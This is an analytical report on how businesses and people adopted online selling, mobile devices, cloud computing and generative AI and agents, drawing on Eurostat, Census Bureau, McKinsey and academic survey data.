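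Large firms also withdrew from online selling, even though they had more money and technical staff. Uhrbach and van Tol found that the share of large firms selling online fell from 23% in 2000 to 16% in 2002, while the share of small firms rose from 6% to 7%. In E-Commerce Times' *Study*, Greg Peterson, an economist at Statistics Canada, said most of the firms that withdrew in 2000 did so because they found that the businesses and people they dealt with were not ready to trade online. A firm can benefit from email as soon as a few of its contacts have it, but an online shop loses money until enough customers will order from it.

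Some of the apparent turnover may be reporting error. In mining and oil extraction, the share of firms selling online fell from 7.1% to 0.4% in one year, which is hard to explain by business decisions alone. Mistakes have a large effect when few firms sell online. If 5% of firms really sold online and 3% of the others said yes by mistake, more than a third of the apparent sellers would be false, and nearly all of those would seem to have stopped a year later. Peterson's account suggests that many firms really did withdraw, but the true turnover was probably lower than the survey figures.

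Online sales grew strongly even while some firms stopped selling online. Canadian private firms took $4.2 billion in orders over the internet in 1999, $7.2 billion in 2000 and $58.2 billion in 2007, when only 8% of firms sold online. A small group of sellers, many of them large, were selling more online. The share of firms selling online did not pass its 1999 level until sometime between 2007 and 2012. Statistics Canada's *Survey of Digital Technology and Internet Use, 2023* (2024), which covers only businesses with at least five employees, found that 25% took orders online in 2019, 33% in 2021, after the pandemic had pushed many firms online, and 32% in 2023.

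## How mobile devices and cloud computing spread through businesses

By 2012, five years after Apple released the first iPhone, about half of European firms with ten or more employees gave staff portable devices that could connect to the internet over a mobile network. Cloud computing spread more slowly. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, opened in 2006, but the share of European firms paying for a cloud service passed half only between 2023 and 2025. The mobile figure leaves out employees who used their own phones for work, and the cloud figure counts a firm that only rents an email service the same as one that runs all its software on rented machines.

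### Devices that firms gave their staff

In January 2010, 27% of EU firms used mobile broadband, meaning fast internet access over a mobile phone network, according to Eurostat's *ICT usage in enterprises 2010* (Giannakouris and Smihily, 2010). Large firms were three times as likely to use it as small ones. A year later the share was 47%, according to a Eurostat release that the blog idtug (2012) reposted. That is a large rise for one year, but a firm could probably count as a user if just one salesperson had a data card in a laptop.

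From 2012, Eurostat asked whether firms gave staff portable devices with a mobile internet connection for business use. A firm counted only if it also paid for the connection, at least up to a limit. Giannakouris and Smihily (2012), in *One in two enterprises provides staff with portable devices*, report that 48% of firms qualified, including 43% of small firms (10 to 49 staff), 71% of medium-sized ones and 88% of those with 250 or more. The question covered both portable computers, which 40% of firms supplied, and smartphones or similar devices, which 39% supplied.

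About 88% of these firms used the devices for email, but only 45%, or about 22% of all EU firms, used them with dedicated business software, for example to manage sales. Ten years later, after the pandemic had sent many employees home, 61.8% of firms let staff reach business software remotely, according to Eurostat's *Online meetings and remote access to enterprise resources* (2023). The later figure is not limited to mobile devices, so mobile use probably grew less than these figures suggest.

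By 2019, 68% of firms supplied devices, according to Eurostat data reported by Novinite. The comparison with 2012 is imperfect because Eurostat reworded the question in 2014 and again in 2018, judging by the data labels at AllThatStats, and because Croatia joined the EU between 2012 and 2019. But new wording alone could hardly explain why the change differed so much between countries. Hungary went from 32% to about 70%, the figure in Budapest Business Journal's *70% of Hungarian firms provide staff with mobile devices* (2020), while the United Kingdom went from 56% to only 60%.

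A firm counts as an adopter even if it supplies only one phone, so the share of staff with a device is much lower than the share of firms that supply them. The staff figures below come from Statistics Finland's *Mobile connections to the Internet used actively in enterprises* (2012), Agence Europe's *Just over a quarter of European workers are equipped* (2020) and, for both Portuguese figures, Statistics Portugal's *In 2022, around 75% of enterprises have persons employed with remote access* (2022).

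| Place and year | Firms that supplied connected devices | Staff who had one |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2012 | 78% | 31% |
| Finland, 2019 | 96% | 54% |
| EU, 2019 | 68% | 28% |
| Bulgaria, 2019 | 46% | 11% |
| Portugal, 2022 | 85.7% | 28.1% |

In Finland, nearly every firm supplied mobile devices by 2019, but almost half of staff still had none. In Portugal, the share of firms supplying devices rose by 17.2 percentage points in a single year, while the share of staff with one rose by only 4.2 points, so many of the new adopters must have equipped only a few people. Even in Norway, an early adopter, Statistics Norway's *7 in 10 enterprises enable employees to work anywhere* (2012) reported that 69% of firms supplied devices but only 34% offered them to at least half of their employees.

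Very small firms kept adopting mobile devices into the 2020s. Among workers in German firms with fewer than ten staff, the share who worked for one that supplied devices rose from 49% in 2018 to 81% in 2024, according to DBnomics' *Use of mobile connections to the internet by employees* (2025). The share who had a device themselves rose from 26% to 46%.

### Phones that employees already owned

Employees could start using mobile devices for work before their firms had decided whether to adopt them, because adding a work email account to a personal smartphone takes minutes and costs the employer nothing. Data on firms' purchases don't include this use, so the evidence comes from surveys of employees.

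In 2013, the market analyst firm Ovum surveyed 4,371 full-time employees of organizations with more than 50 staff in 19 countries. About two thirds of those who owned a smartphone used it for work, a practice known as "bring your own device" (BYOD). TechRadar's *Ovum survey finds BYOD on the rise* gives the share as 68.8%, and eWeek's *Businesses Must Adapt to Permanent BYOD Presence* gives it as 67.8%. Of the employees who did this, 15.4% did so without the IT department's knowledge and 20.9% did so despite a policy against it.

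Ovum's tablet figures compare employees with employers more directly. Out-Law News' *Rise in use of tablets issued by employers* (2013) reports that 17.6% of respondents had a tablet from their employer, up from 12.5% in 2012. Over the same year, the share who owned a tablet themselves rose from 28.4% to 44.5%, and 69.7% of these owners used theirs for business. About 31% of all respondents used their own tablet for work, nearly twice as many as had one from their employer.

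Ovum's 2012 survey suggested that many firms had made no decision about staff using their own devices. Security Magazine's *BYOD programs pose security risk for businesses* reports that nearly half of the respondents' IT departments either did not know about the practice or ignored it, and 8.1% actively discouraged it. However, employees may not know what their IT department knows, and some of these departments may have had unannounced plans.

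The data on the use of personal phones for work are weak, and much of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Cisco's *BYOD Horizons Global Top10 Insights* (2012), for example, found that 42% of knowledge workers owned the smartphone they used for work, and Cisco sells the network equipment that such phones connect to. Ovum left out organizations with 50 or fewer staff, which make up most firms. Its smartphone figure is also a share of the employees who owned a smartphone, so it overstates the share of all employees. Electronic Specifier's *SMEs are more likely to suffer cyber attacks than larger firms* later reported that 46% of British businesses allowed staff to use personal devices for regular work. That figure doesn't measure how many employees did so, because few may use their own devices even where it is allowed, and many may do so despite a ban.

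Official statistics from the early years contain little about personal devices at work. The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2017* (2017) has a section on them, but it came out ten years after the iPhone. The available surveys are too few and too different from one another to support an adoption curve. They do indicate that in the early 2010s personal devices were common at work in larger organizations, and that personal tablets outnumbered those supplied by employers. The dates in Eurostat's series are therefore too late to show when employees first got company email on their phones.

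### Cloud computing in Europe

Eurostat counts a firm as a cloud user only if it pays for services that run on a provider's servers, can be scaled up or down, and can be used on demand. In Latvia, 51.9% of firms used a cloud service in 2025, but only 44.1% paid for one, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia. Other surveys give higher rates. Ipsos' *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2017* (2017), produced for the British government, found that cloud use among British businesses rose from 49% in 2016 to 59% in 2017. Eurostat's figure for Britain in 2018 was 42%.

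Eurostat has also published two different sets of EU totals. The rows marked "with UK" come from Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018). The other totals come from its current series, as reported by EUbusiness and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026). The rates by firm size in that series come from a news item on the blog Talanews (2026), and some of them are calculated from Eurostat's published changes. All the rates are firm-weighted.

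| Year | EU total | All firms | Large firms (250 or more staff) | Small firms (10 to 49 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | With UK | 19% | 35% | 17% |
| 2016 | With UK | 21% | – | – |
| 2018 | With UK | 26% | 56% | 23% |
| 2014 | Without UK | 17.8% | – | – |
| 2023 | Without UK | 45.3% | 77.8% | 41.8% |
| 2025 | Without UK | 52.7% | 84.7% | 49.3% |

The two totals for 2014 differ mainly because the United Kingdom has since left the EU. British firms used cloud computing more than average, so removing them lowers the total. The effect was probably larger in 2018. If British firms made up a tenth of EU firms, removing them would reduce the 26% to about 24%. Comparing the old figure for 2018 with the new one for 2023 would therefore understate the growth by about two percentage points.

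After that correction, cloud use grew by about four points a year from 2018 to 2023 and by 3.7 points a year from 2023 to 2025. It had grown by only one point a year between 2014 and 2016. This is the slow start and steeper middle of a long S-shaped curve, but the data cannot show whether the curve has begun to flatten.

Large firms used cloud computing more than small firms throughout, and the gap widened from 18 percentage points in 2014 to 33 in 2018 and about 35 in 2025. Small firms were still using the cloud less in 2025 than large firms had in 2018. Small firms make up about 83% of the firms in Eurostat's survey, so the overall rate stays close to theirs. Firms with fewer than ten staff, which the totals omit, are further behind. In Spain, 11.8% of them paid for cloud services in 2025, according to DBnomics' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise* (2025), whereas 22%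 of larger Spanish firms had done so by 2018.

Countries differ even more than size classes. In 2014, 51% of Finnish enterprises used cloud services, according to Statistics Finland's *One-half of enterprises use cloud services* (2014), which is close to the EU's rate in 2025. Bulgaria's rate in 2025 was 17.8%, the same as the EU's in 2014. By this measure, the EU was about eleven years behind Finland, and Bulgaria was about eleven years behind the EU. These gaps can change, though. Italy's rate was below the EU average in 2018, at 23%, but was the second highest in 2025, at 75.6%.

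Slow internet lines explain some of the delay. DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis (2020), in *Cloud computing and firm growth*, studied British firms as fast fibre lines reached them. Firms with access to fibre, and those with shorter cables to the telephone exchange, which gave faster connections, were more likely to adopt cloud services other than email, which worked over ordinary broadband. Some firms that look like late adopters were therefore waiting for a fast enough connection, much as Alabama farmers had to wait for hybrid corn suited to their area.

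Most EU firms that pay for cloud services use them for everyday software. In 2025, 85.2% of these firms used the cloud for email and 71.7% for office software, while 28.2% rented computing power to run their own programs. The share of all EU firms renting computing power this way rose from about 3% in 2014 to about 15% in 2025. So far, most firms that have moved to the cloud have rented standard products that somebody else maintains, much as most firms in 2000 used the web for email and browsing.

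### Which American firms moved first

The economists Nicholas Bloom and Nicolas Pierri found a different order of adoption in the United States when they studied more than a million firms. *Cloudy with a chance of disruption*, an article about the study from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Bloom is a senior fellow, reports that the share of firms using the cloud rose from 0.3% in 2010 to 7% in 2016. That is growth of about 70% a year. The article describes cloud use as more than doubling every year, but that would have brought the share above 19% by 2016.

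Bloom and Pierri found the highest cloud adoption rates, 10 to 15%, among firms with fewer than 25 employees. Firms with about 100 employees had the lowest rates, and those with 500 or more were in between, at 5 to 10%. Young firms also adopted faster than old ones. Large, established firms had been the first to adopt personal computers and e-commerce, which is the more usual pattern.

DeStefano and colleagues use cost to explain the difference between young and older firms. A firm that buys its own servers must pay for them before it knows whether it will need them, and must employ people to run them, while a firm that rents pays for what it uses. They mention Animoto, which went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days after a surge in demand. This would have been impossible if it had needed to buy and install the machines. They add that older firms may have large investments in software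 that is hard to move to a provider's machines, which would also favour young firms.

However, the adoption rates by firm size are hard to reconcile with the overall rate. Most American firms have fewer than 25 employees, so if 10 to 15% of those had adopted, the overall rate should have been above 7%. Either the firms in the data were larger than American firms in general, or the two sets of figures refer to different periods.

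The Census Bureau then ran a much larger survey, sending its 2018 Annual Business Survey to about 850,000 firms. The law requires firms to respond, and 68.7% did. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) reports that 78.4% of firms with at least one IT function bought at least one cloud service in 2017. About a quarter bought cloud services for all their IT functions. The most common uses were billing and security, and the least common was data analysis.

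The 78.4% rate depends heavily on a statistical model. Tens of thousands of firms skipped the technology questions or answered "don't know", probably because the person filling in the form was a financial analyst who had no figures on IT use. The economists estimated the missing answers from each firm's size, industry, age, average pay, location and answers about its digital records. Without these estimates, the rate is 54.1%. The rate also excludes firms that perform none of the listed IT functions, since they had none to move to the cloud.

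Even 54.1% is nearly eight times Bloom and Pierri's figure for the year before. Cloud use cannot have grown that much in a year, so the two sources must measure different things. The Census Bureau asked about eight functions separately, and a shop that paid for online billing software could answer yes. The American figure is also at least twice the EU's 26% for 2018, and differences between the questions probably explain much of that gap too.

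The Census data support Bloom and Pierri's finding that young firms were more likely to use the cloud, but not that small firms were. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 74% of those up to five years old bought cloud services, compared with 58% of those over 20 years old. But larger firms had the highest rates, as in Europe. Small American firms may have led in the first years before large ones overtook them, though in Europe large firms were already twice as likely as small ones to use the cloud in 2014. There is stronger evidence that cloud computing appealed to young firms more than earlier business technologies had.

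The survey also showed that newer technologies built on earlier ones. Only about 10% of firms used any of the advanced technologies on the bureau's list, which included machine learning and robots. Most of those firms already kept digital records and bought cloud services.

### Four years to learn the cloud

Adoption surveys date a firm's cloud use from its first purchase. In *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2024) examined what happened afterwards, using records of how busy nearly 100,000 firms kept their rented processors. These records show how efficiently each firm uses what it buys, because a firm that rents a large machine and leaves it mostly idle is paying for capacity it does not need.

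Firms became 33% more efficient in their first year, and their efficiency levelled off only after four years. The firms that started out least efficient improved fastest, which reduced the differences between firms by 60% over time. Large differences remained after ten years.

A firm therefore starts using a technology well later than its adoption date suggests. In 2025, 52.7% of EU firms paid for cloud services, and at least 7.4 percentage points of that came from firms that had not been paying in 2023, so at least 14% of cloud users were still early in the learning period. The four-year learning period applies only to rented computing power, which most European cloud users do not buy. A firm that rents an email service has much less to learn, so its learning period is probably shorter.

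Most of the improvement happened within individual divisions of a firm, and little knowledge passed between them. One department of a large company can therefore have four years of cloud experience while another has none, yet surveys count the company as a single adopter.

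## How generative AI and AI agents are spreading through businesses

One in five EU firms with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from one in twelve in 2023. In the United States, about a quarter of all firms with employees used it by the autumn of 2026. Most of them use it for a few tasks, chiefly writing, and few executives have seen any effect on jobs or productivity. AI agents have spread less, and mainly in large companies. Some firms have agents they never decided to buy, because software suppliers add them to products the firms already have.

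### The share of firms that use AI

Eurostat's survey counts a firm as a user if it uses at least one AI technology. The EU rates below come from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, except the 2024 rate, which is from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Eurostat had not published an EU total for 2026 by early December, so the 2026 figures are national ones from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) for Germany, and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) for Latvia.

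| Place | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 7.7% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20.0% | – |
| Finland | – | – | – | 38% | 55% |
| Germany | – | – | – | 26% | 37% |
| Latvia | – | – | – | 12.2% | 18.5% |

The EU rate barely moved between 2021 and 2023, then rose by 5.4 points in one year and 6.5 points in the next. The three national rates started 2026 from very different levels, but each grew by 42% to 52% in a year. If the EU rate grew in the same proportion, it would be about 28 to 30% in 2026. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only three countries, although one of them is the EU's largest economy.

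These figures include kinds of AI that are older than ChatGPT, such as software that searches large volumes of text for patterns. Nearly all of the 7.7% of firms counted in 2021 must have been using these older kinds. In 2025, about 10% of EU firms used AI to generate images, video or audio, and 9% used it to generate text, speech or code. Some firms did both, so between 10% and 19% used generative AI in at least one of these ways. The most common use was analysing written text, at about 12%, which is hard to classify because firms can now do it with a chatbot as well as with older software.

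AI use varies widely within Europe. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. More than 60% of EU firms in information and communication used AI, compared with about 12% or fewer in construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants. Use also varies with firm size. In Latvia in 2026, 62.9% of large firms used AI, compared with 15.3% of small ones.

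The American series comes from the Census Bureau's BTOS, which also covers AI of every kind and includes the smallest employers. Under its original, narrow question about producing goods or services, the share of businesses using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023, as Tabarrok notes, to about 10% in late 2025. Under the broader question about any business function, the share rose from 17.3% in the two weeks to November 16, 2025, to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026. The increase sped up during that period, from 1.6 points in the 16 weeks to March 8, 2026, to 5.7 points in the next 30 weeks, according to Kent Applied's list of rounds.

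American businesses predicted this growth fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The share using it passed 22% in early August. By contrast, Canadian firms around 2000 went online faster than they had planned.

AI use grew first among larger firms. The U.S. Census Bureau found that it rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. In May, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with under 20% of firms with up to four. By early October, Willison's averages over six survey rounds were 40.7% for the largest firms and 23.3% for the smallest, so use had started to grow among very small firms too. Industry matters about as much as size. In May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared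 with about 14% of retailers.

The European and American adoption rates cannot be compared directly, because the surveys cover different firms and ask different questions. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two on the one purpose that both surveys asked about, producing goods or services. In 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI for that purpose. Their own surveys in early 2026 found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. They argue that even the broader BTOS question probably misses some use that the European survey counts.

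Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and workers' characteristics accounted for 55% of the transatlantic gap in AI use among workers. Whether employers encouraged their staff to use AI accounted for nearly all the rest. This does not prove that encouragement causes use, since managers may encourage what staff already do, but it does suggest that attitudes inside firms matter for a technology that costs little to try.

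### How much firms use it

Most American firms that use AI use it in only a few parts of the business. The Census Bureau asked supplementary questions about 15 business functions in the winter of 2025–26, and 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Production, distribution and purchasing of supplies were among the least common.

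Firms also used generative AI for a narrow range of tasks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for finding information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About two thirds reported three tasks or fewer. In 66% of firms using AI, it only helped with tasks that people still did. Of the firms that had used AI to replace people in some tasks, 71% had done so for only a small number.

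Few firms have changed their number of employees because of AI. In Tabarrok's comparison of the bureau's survey answers, 2.8% of businesses in the winter of 2023–24 reported that AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, and 2.6% reported that it had reduced it. In the winter of 2025–26, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. The share reporting any effect fell slightly even though the share using AI roughly doubled, from about 5% to about 10%, under the bureau's original question.

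In the Census study, firms that used AI in more business functions, or had spent more on adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Once the economists accounted for those two measures, firms whose workers used AI for more tasks were no more likely to report cuts. A firm whose employees draft letters with a chatbot has probably changed much less than one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI, though both would report using AI.

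Surveys of workers also show wide but shallow use. In the United States, Bick and colleagues estimated the share of workers using generative AI in each occupation and for each job task. The share was at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of tasks.

Yotzov and colleagues found much the same when they surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text with a language model. More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Over 90% reported no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on its sales per employee.

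Those executives expected larger effects over the following three years, predicting that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Predictions of this kind have been inaccurate so far. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% of those whose organizations used AI said that it had, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

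The executives expected 75% of firms to be using AI within three years, only six percentage points more than already were, which hints at where adoption may level off. This forecast may prove too low, as the Canadian firms' plans for the internet did. But if it is right, about a quarter of the firms in the survey will still not be using AI by then, and the share could be larger among very small firms.

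Workers report that generative AI saves them time, but the executives think productivity has not changed. In *Mind the Gap*, users of generative AI estimated how much time it had saved them in the past week. Averaged over all American workers, including those who don't use it, the saving was 2.3% of working time, or about 55 minutes in a 40-hour week. The estimates for European countries ranged from 1.0% to 1.8%. Both reports could be accurate, because a worker who saves an hour may spend it on something that doesn't raise sales. Workers may also overestimate the saving, and a change of 1 or 2% would be hard for an executive to notice.

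Tinkoff and colleagues found a similar gap in McKinsey's 2026 survey. 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes. The 37% figure was unchanged from a year earlier, although more organizations were using AI widely.

### Growth inside the firms that already pay

An adoption rate stops rising once every likely firm has adopted, even if those firms go on to use the technology much more. To measure that later growth, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the centrally managed version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations. The records cover organizations that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI employed the researchers or paid them as contractors.

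The economists measured use in output tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model produces. Total use grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. These firms accounted for about half of the total growth, because for every token produced in June 2025 there were six more in March 2026, and about three of those came from them.

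That increase is much faster than the rise in any adoption rate, but it overstates the growth in useful work by an unknown amount. Longer answers use more tokens, so newer models could have raised the total by writing more, even if employees had asked no more questions than before.

American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than others, and spent more on research and on selling and administration. The comparison is imperfect because companies without ChatGPT Enterprise may use a rival's product. The economists point out that if companies that buy from rivals resemble ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the comparison understates the differences between adopters and non-adopters.

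Use was widespread but uneven among the customers' employees. Marketing and communications staff sent more messages than executives, and early-career employees sent many more than senior ones. The 1.5 hours a week that executives report for themselves may therefore be a poor estimate of their staff's use. Common uses were writing, communication and summarizing information, as in the Census data.

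These results on staff and tasks cover only organizations that were still active six months after they signed up. Leaving out those that had quit could matter, since many Canadian firms stopped selling online soon after they started. However, a company that has bought a central subscription for its staff is less likely to quit than a firm trying out a free chatbot.

### Agents in large and small organizations

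The BTOS does not ask about agents separately, so it counts a firm whose software sends emails by itself the same as one that drafts them with a chatbot. The best figures on agents for 2026 come from McKinsey's survey, which ran in May and June. In it, Tinkoff and colleagues defined agents as systems that use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and similar products, to plan and carry out several steps of a job by themselves, with effects in the real world. That definition excludes a chatbot with standing instructions, though some respondents may not have applied it strictly.

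McKinsey asked how far each respondent's organization had progressed in using agents in at least one business function. "Scaling" is the stage after experiments and pilots. The percentages are of all respondents, including those whose organizations do not use AI. In 2026, 595 respondents worked for organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion and 1,035 for smaller ones.

| Yearly revenue | Survey | Scaling agents | Piloting or experimenting | Not using agents |
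|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 2025 | 27% | 43% | 30% |
| $1 billion or more | 2026 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Less than $1 billion | 2025 | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Less than $1 billion | 2026 | 22% | 37% | 41% |

The share of large organizations scaling agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, while the share not using them fell by only three, so most of the increase must have come from organizations that were already trying agents out. These shares barely changed among smaller organizations. Different people answered the survey each year, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the difference in growth between large and small organizations is much bigger than that.

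The Montana Standard reported a widely repeated finding from the 2025 survey as 23% of companies scaling agents and another 39% experimenting with them. The percentages are shares of the 1,993 people in 105 countries who responded, not of companies. Weighting the two groups in the 2026 survey by number of respondents gives roughly 29% scaling agents, up from 23%.

An organization can scale AI agents in one function without using them in most others. The share of organizations scaling agents was highest in IT, at 12%, followed by knowledge management (organizing a company's documents and know-how) at 11% and software engineering at 10%. It was lowest in manufacturing, at 3%. Among technology companies, 31% were scaling agents in software engineering. Of all respondents, 47% said their organizations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, while about 20% said the same of agents.

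About 20% of respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their organization's use of it. Agents tend to cost more than chats because they usually call a model many times to finish one task.

Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents worked for organizations that used AI, and 22% of those in the group of smaller companies were scaling agents, or about a quarter of the AI users. If the same ratio held among the 25% of American firms that used AI in the autumn of 2026, about 6% of all American firms would be scaling agents, and about 17% would be scaling, piloting or experimenting with them. Both estimates are rough and probably too high, because McKinsey's group of smaller companies can include some with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, whereas 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees.

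OpenAI's records show little agent use through the end of March 2026. ChatGPT Enterprise increasingly came with Codex, an agent that writes and runs computer code, but chats and other uses without agents still produced the overwhelming majority of the tokens. Because agents produce many tokens for each task, heavy use by even a minority of employees should have been visible in the total. However, the records leave out agents that companies built themselves on OpenAI's models and all agents from other suppliers. They also end a month before McKinsey's survey began. An organization could therefore be scaling an agent in its IT department that doesn't appear in these data.

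Few businesses seem to let software act without a person's approval. In a survey for the European Commission, published in October 2026, 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms used AI or "algorithmic management", which is software that helps managers organize or monitor work. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), most users described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions. Algorithmic management doesn't always involve AI, so the 42% is not comparable with Eurostat's rate. The 2% measures automated decisions, not the use of agents, which can also carry out long routine work between two human decisions.

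### Agents that nobody decided to buy

Suppliers can add agents to software that firms already use. Some organizations got Codex this way, as part of ChatGPT Enterprise. A company that signed up for a chatbot in early 2024 might therefore have had a coding agent two years later without a new purchase. Because the company already counted as an AI user, gaining the agent would not have changed any adoption rate.

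In a study of ways to measure AI's economic effects, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026), a research organization, warns that surveys can miss AI inside specialized programs because the people who use them may not recognize it. Similarly, Bick and colleagues note that respondents may not think of reading the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results as using AI. An agent that visibly sends emails is easier to notice than a summary, but a manager who fills in a survey might not know about an agent that updates customer records in the background. Some of the 27% of large organizations that reported no agents may therefore have had one.

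Employees can also bring AI to work themselves. In the Census data, 23% of firms had workers who used AI for their tasks, but only 18% used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of all firms, workers used AI but the firm did not report using it in a business function. The true share was higher, because some firms used AI in a function while reporting no use by workers. Not all of this use was against the rules, since an owner who edits letters with a chatbot may not regard that as a business function.

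Personal agents make this kind of use riskier. A chatbot on a personal account receives only what the employee enters or uploads, while an agent with access to the employee's work mailbox can read every message and send new ones in the employee's name. Where the firm's software lets users approve such connections themselves, employees can set one up in a few clicks without asking the IT department, much as they once added work email to their own phones. Neither source on agents above would record this use reliably. McKinsey asked about organizations' use, and a respondent may not count a colleague's private subscription as part of that. OpenAI's enterprise records exclude personal accounts.

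Firms can also build agents instead of buying them. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could make it in-house with coding agents. The share was 41% in technology companies. Most of these programs are probably ordinary software, but an employee can also use a coding agent to write a program that calls a language model every morning and acts on the answer. The firm then has a new agent that its purchasing department has not reviewed.

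## Was generative AI faster?

Generative AI spread faster among people than the personal computer or the internet did, but it has not spread faster among firms than the web did. By May 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%. About a quarter of US firms used AI in October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas about half of Canadian firms were online four years after the internet opened to commercial traffic. AI has spread through firms faster than cloud computing did.

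### People

Much of the evidence that generative AI spread unusually fast comes from one study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), which compares it with older technologies. Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They reused questions that the Census Bureau began asking Americans in October 1984 about whether they used a computer for their job and whether they used one at home, replacing the computer with generative AI. They counted each technology's age from its first mass-market product, dating PCs from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

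After two years, 39% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet. PCs had reached 20% after three years.

The internet figure is less comparable than the PC figure. The Census Bureau first asked about the internet in 2001, so the economists took earlier rates from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that estimates use from subscriber data. Those rates cover people of all ages, and children and retired people probably used the internet less than working-age adults. But people aged 18 to 64 made up roughly 60% of Americans, so even if nobody else had been online, a rate of 20% for everyone would have meant that about a third of them used the internet, still a smaller share than for generative AI.

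The economists recruited their respondents online, which could have attracted people comfortable with technology. They checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024, and the economists found 29% later that year. An unrepresentative panel is therefore unlikely to explain a 19-point lead.

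Bick, Blandin and Deming have since raised their estimates. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) puts the share of adults using generative AI at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026.

European data also suggest that generative AI spread faster than the internet. For each of 35 countries, Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, looked for the year when internet use was close to the 2025 rate of generative AI use. Sixteen countries had a match, in years from 2003 to 2010. In Spain, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, and 36.6% had used the internet in 2003. Greece did not reach a matching level of internet use until 2010. Counting from 1995, the internet took eight to fifteen years in these sixteen countries to reach the level that generative AI reached in under three.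 However, the method leaves out most countries where the internet spread early. In Germany, Sweden and ten other EU countries, internet use was already well above the 2025 level of generative AI use in the first year with complete figures, so generative AI's lead there was probably smaller.

### Workers

The economists first found almost no difference between the use of generative AI and computers at work. In 2024, 27% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer for theirs in 1984. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%, so nearly all of generative AI's overall lead over the PC came from personal use.

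The first survey round alone, in August 2024, put use of generative AI at work at 28%, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. The October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised its estimate of overall use to 45% but still described adoption at work as being as fast as the PC's. The version published in the journal *Management Science* in 2026 described it as faster.

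The 27% figure for work in the published abstract is the share of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week, which was 23% in the earlier version. The PC's 25% is comparable to the share who use generative AI for their job at all. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, now put that share at 33.3% for the third quarter of 2024 and 31.0% for the fourth.

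The 25% probably overstates how quickly workers took up the PC. The Census Bureau asked about computers of any kind, so a clerk using a terminal connected to a mainframe could answer yes. Offices had used such terminals long before 1981.

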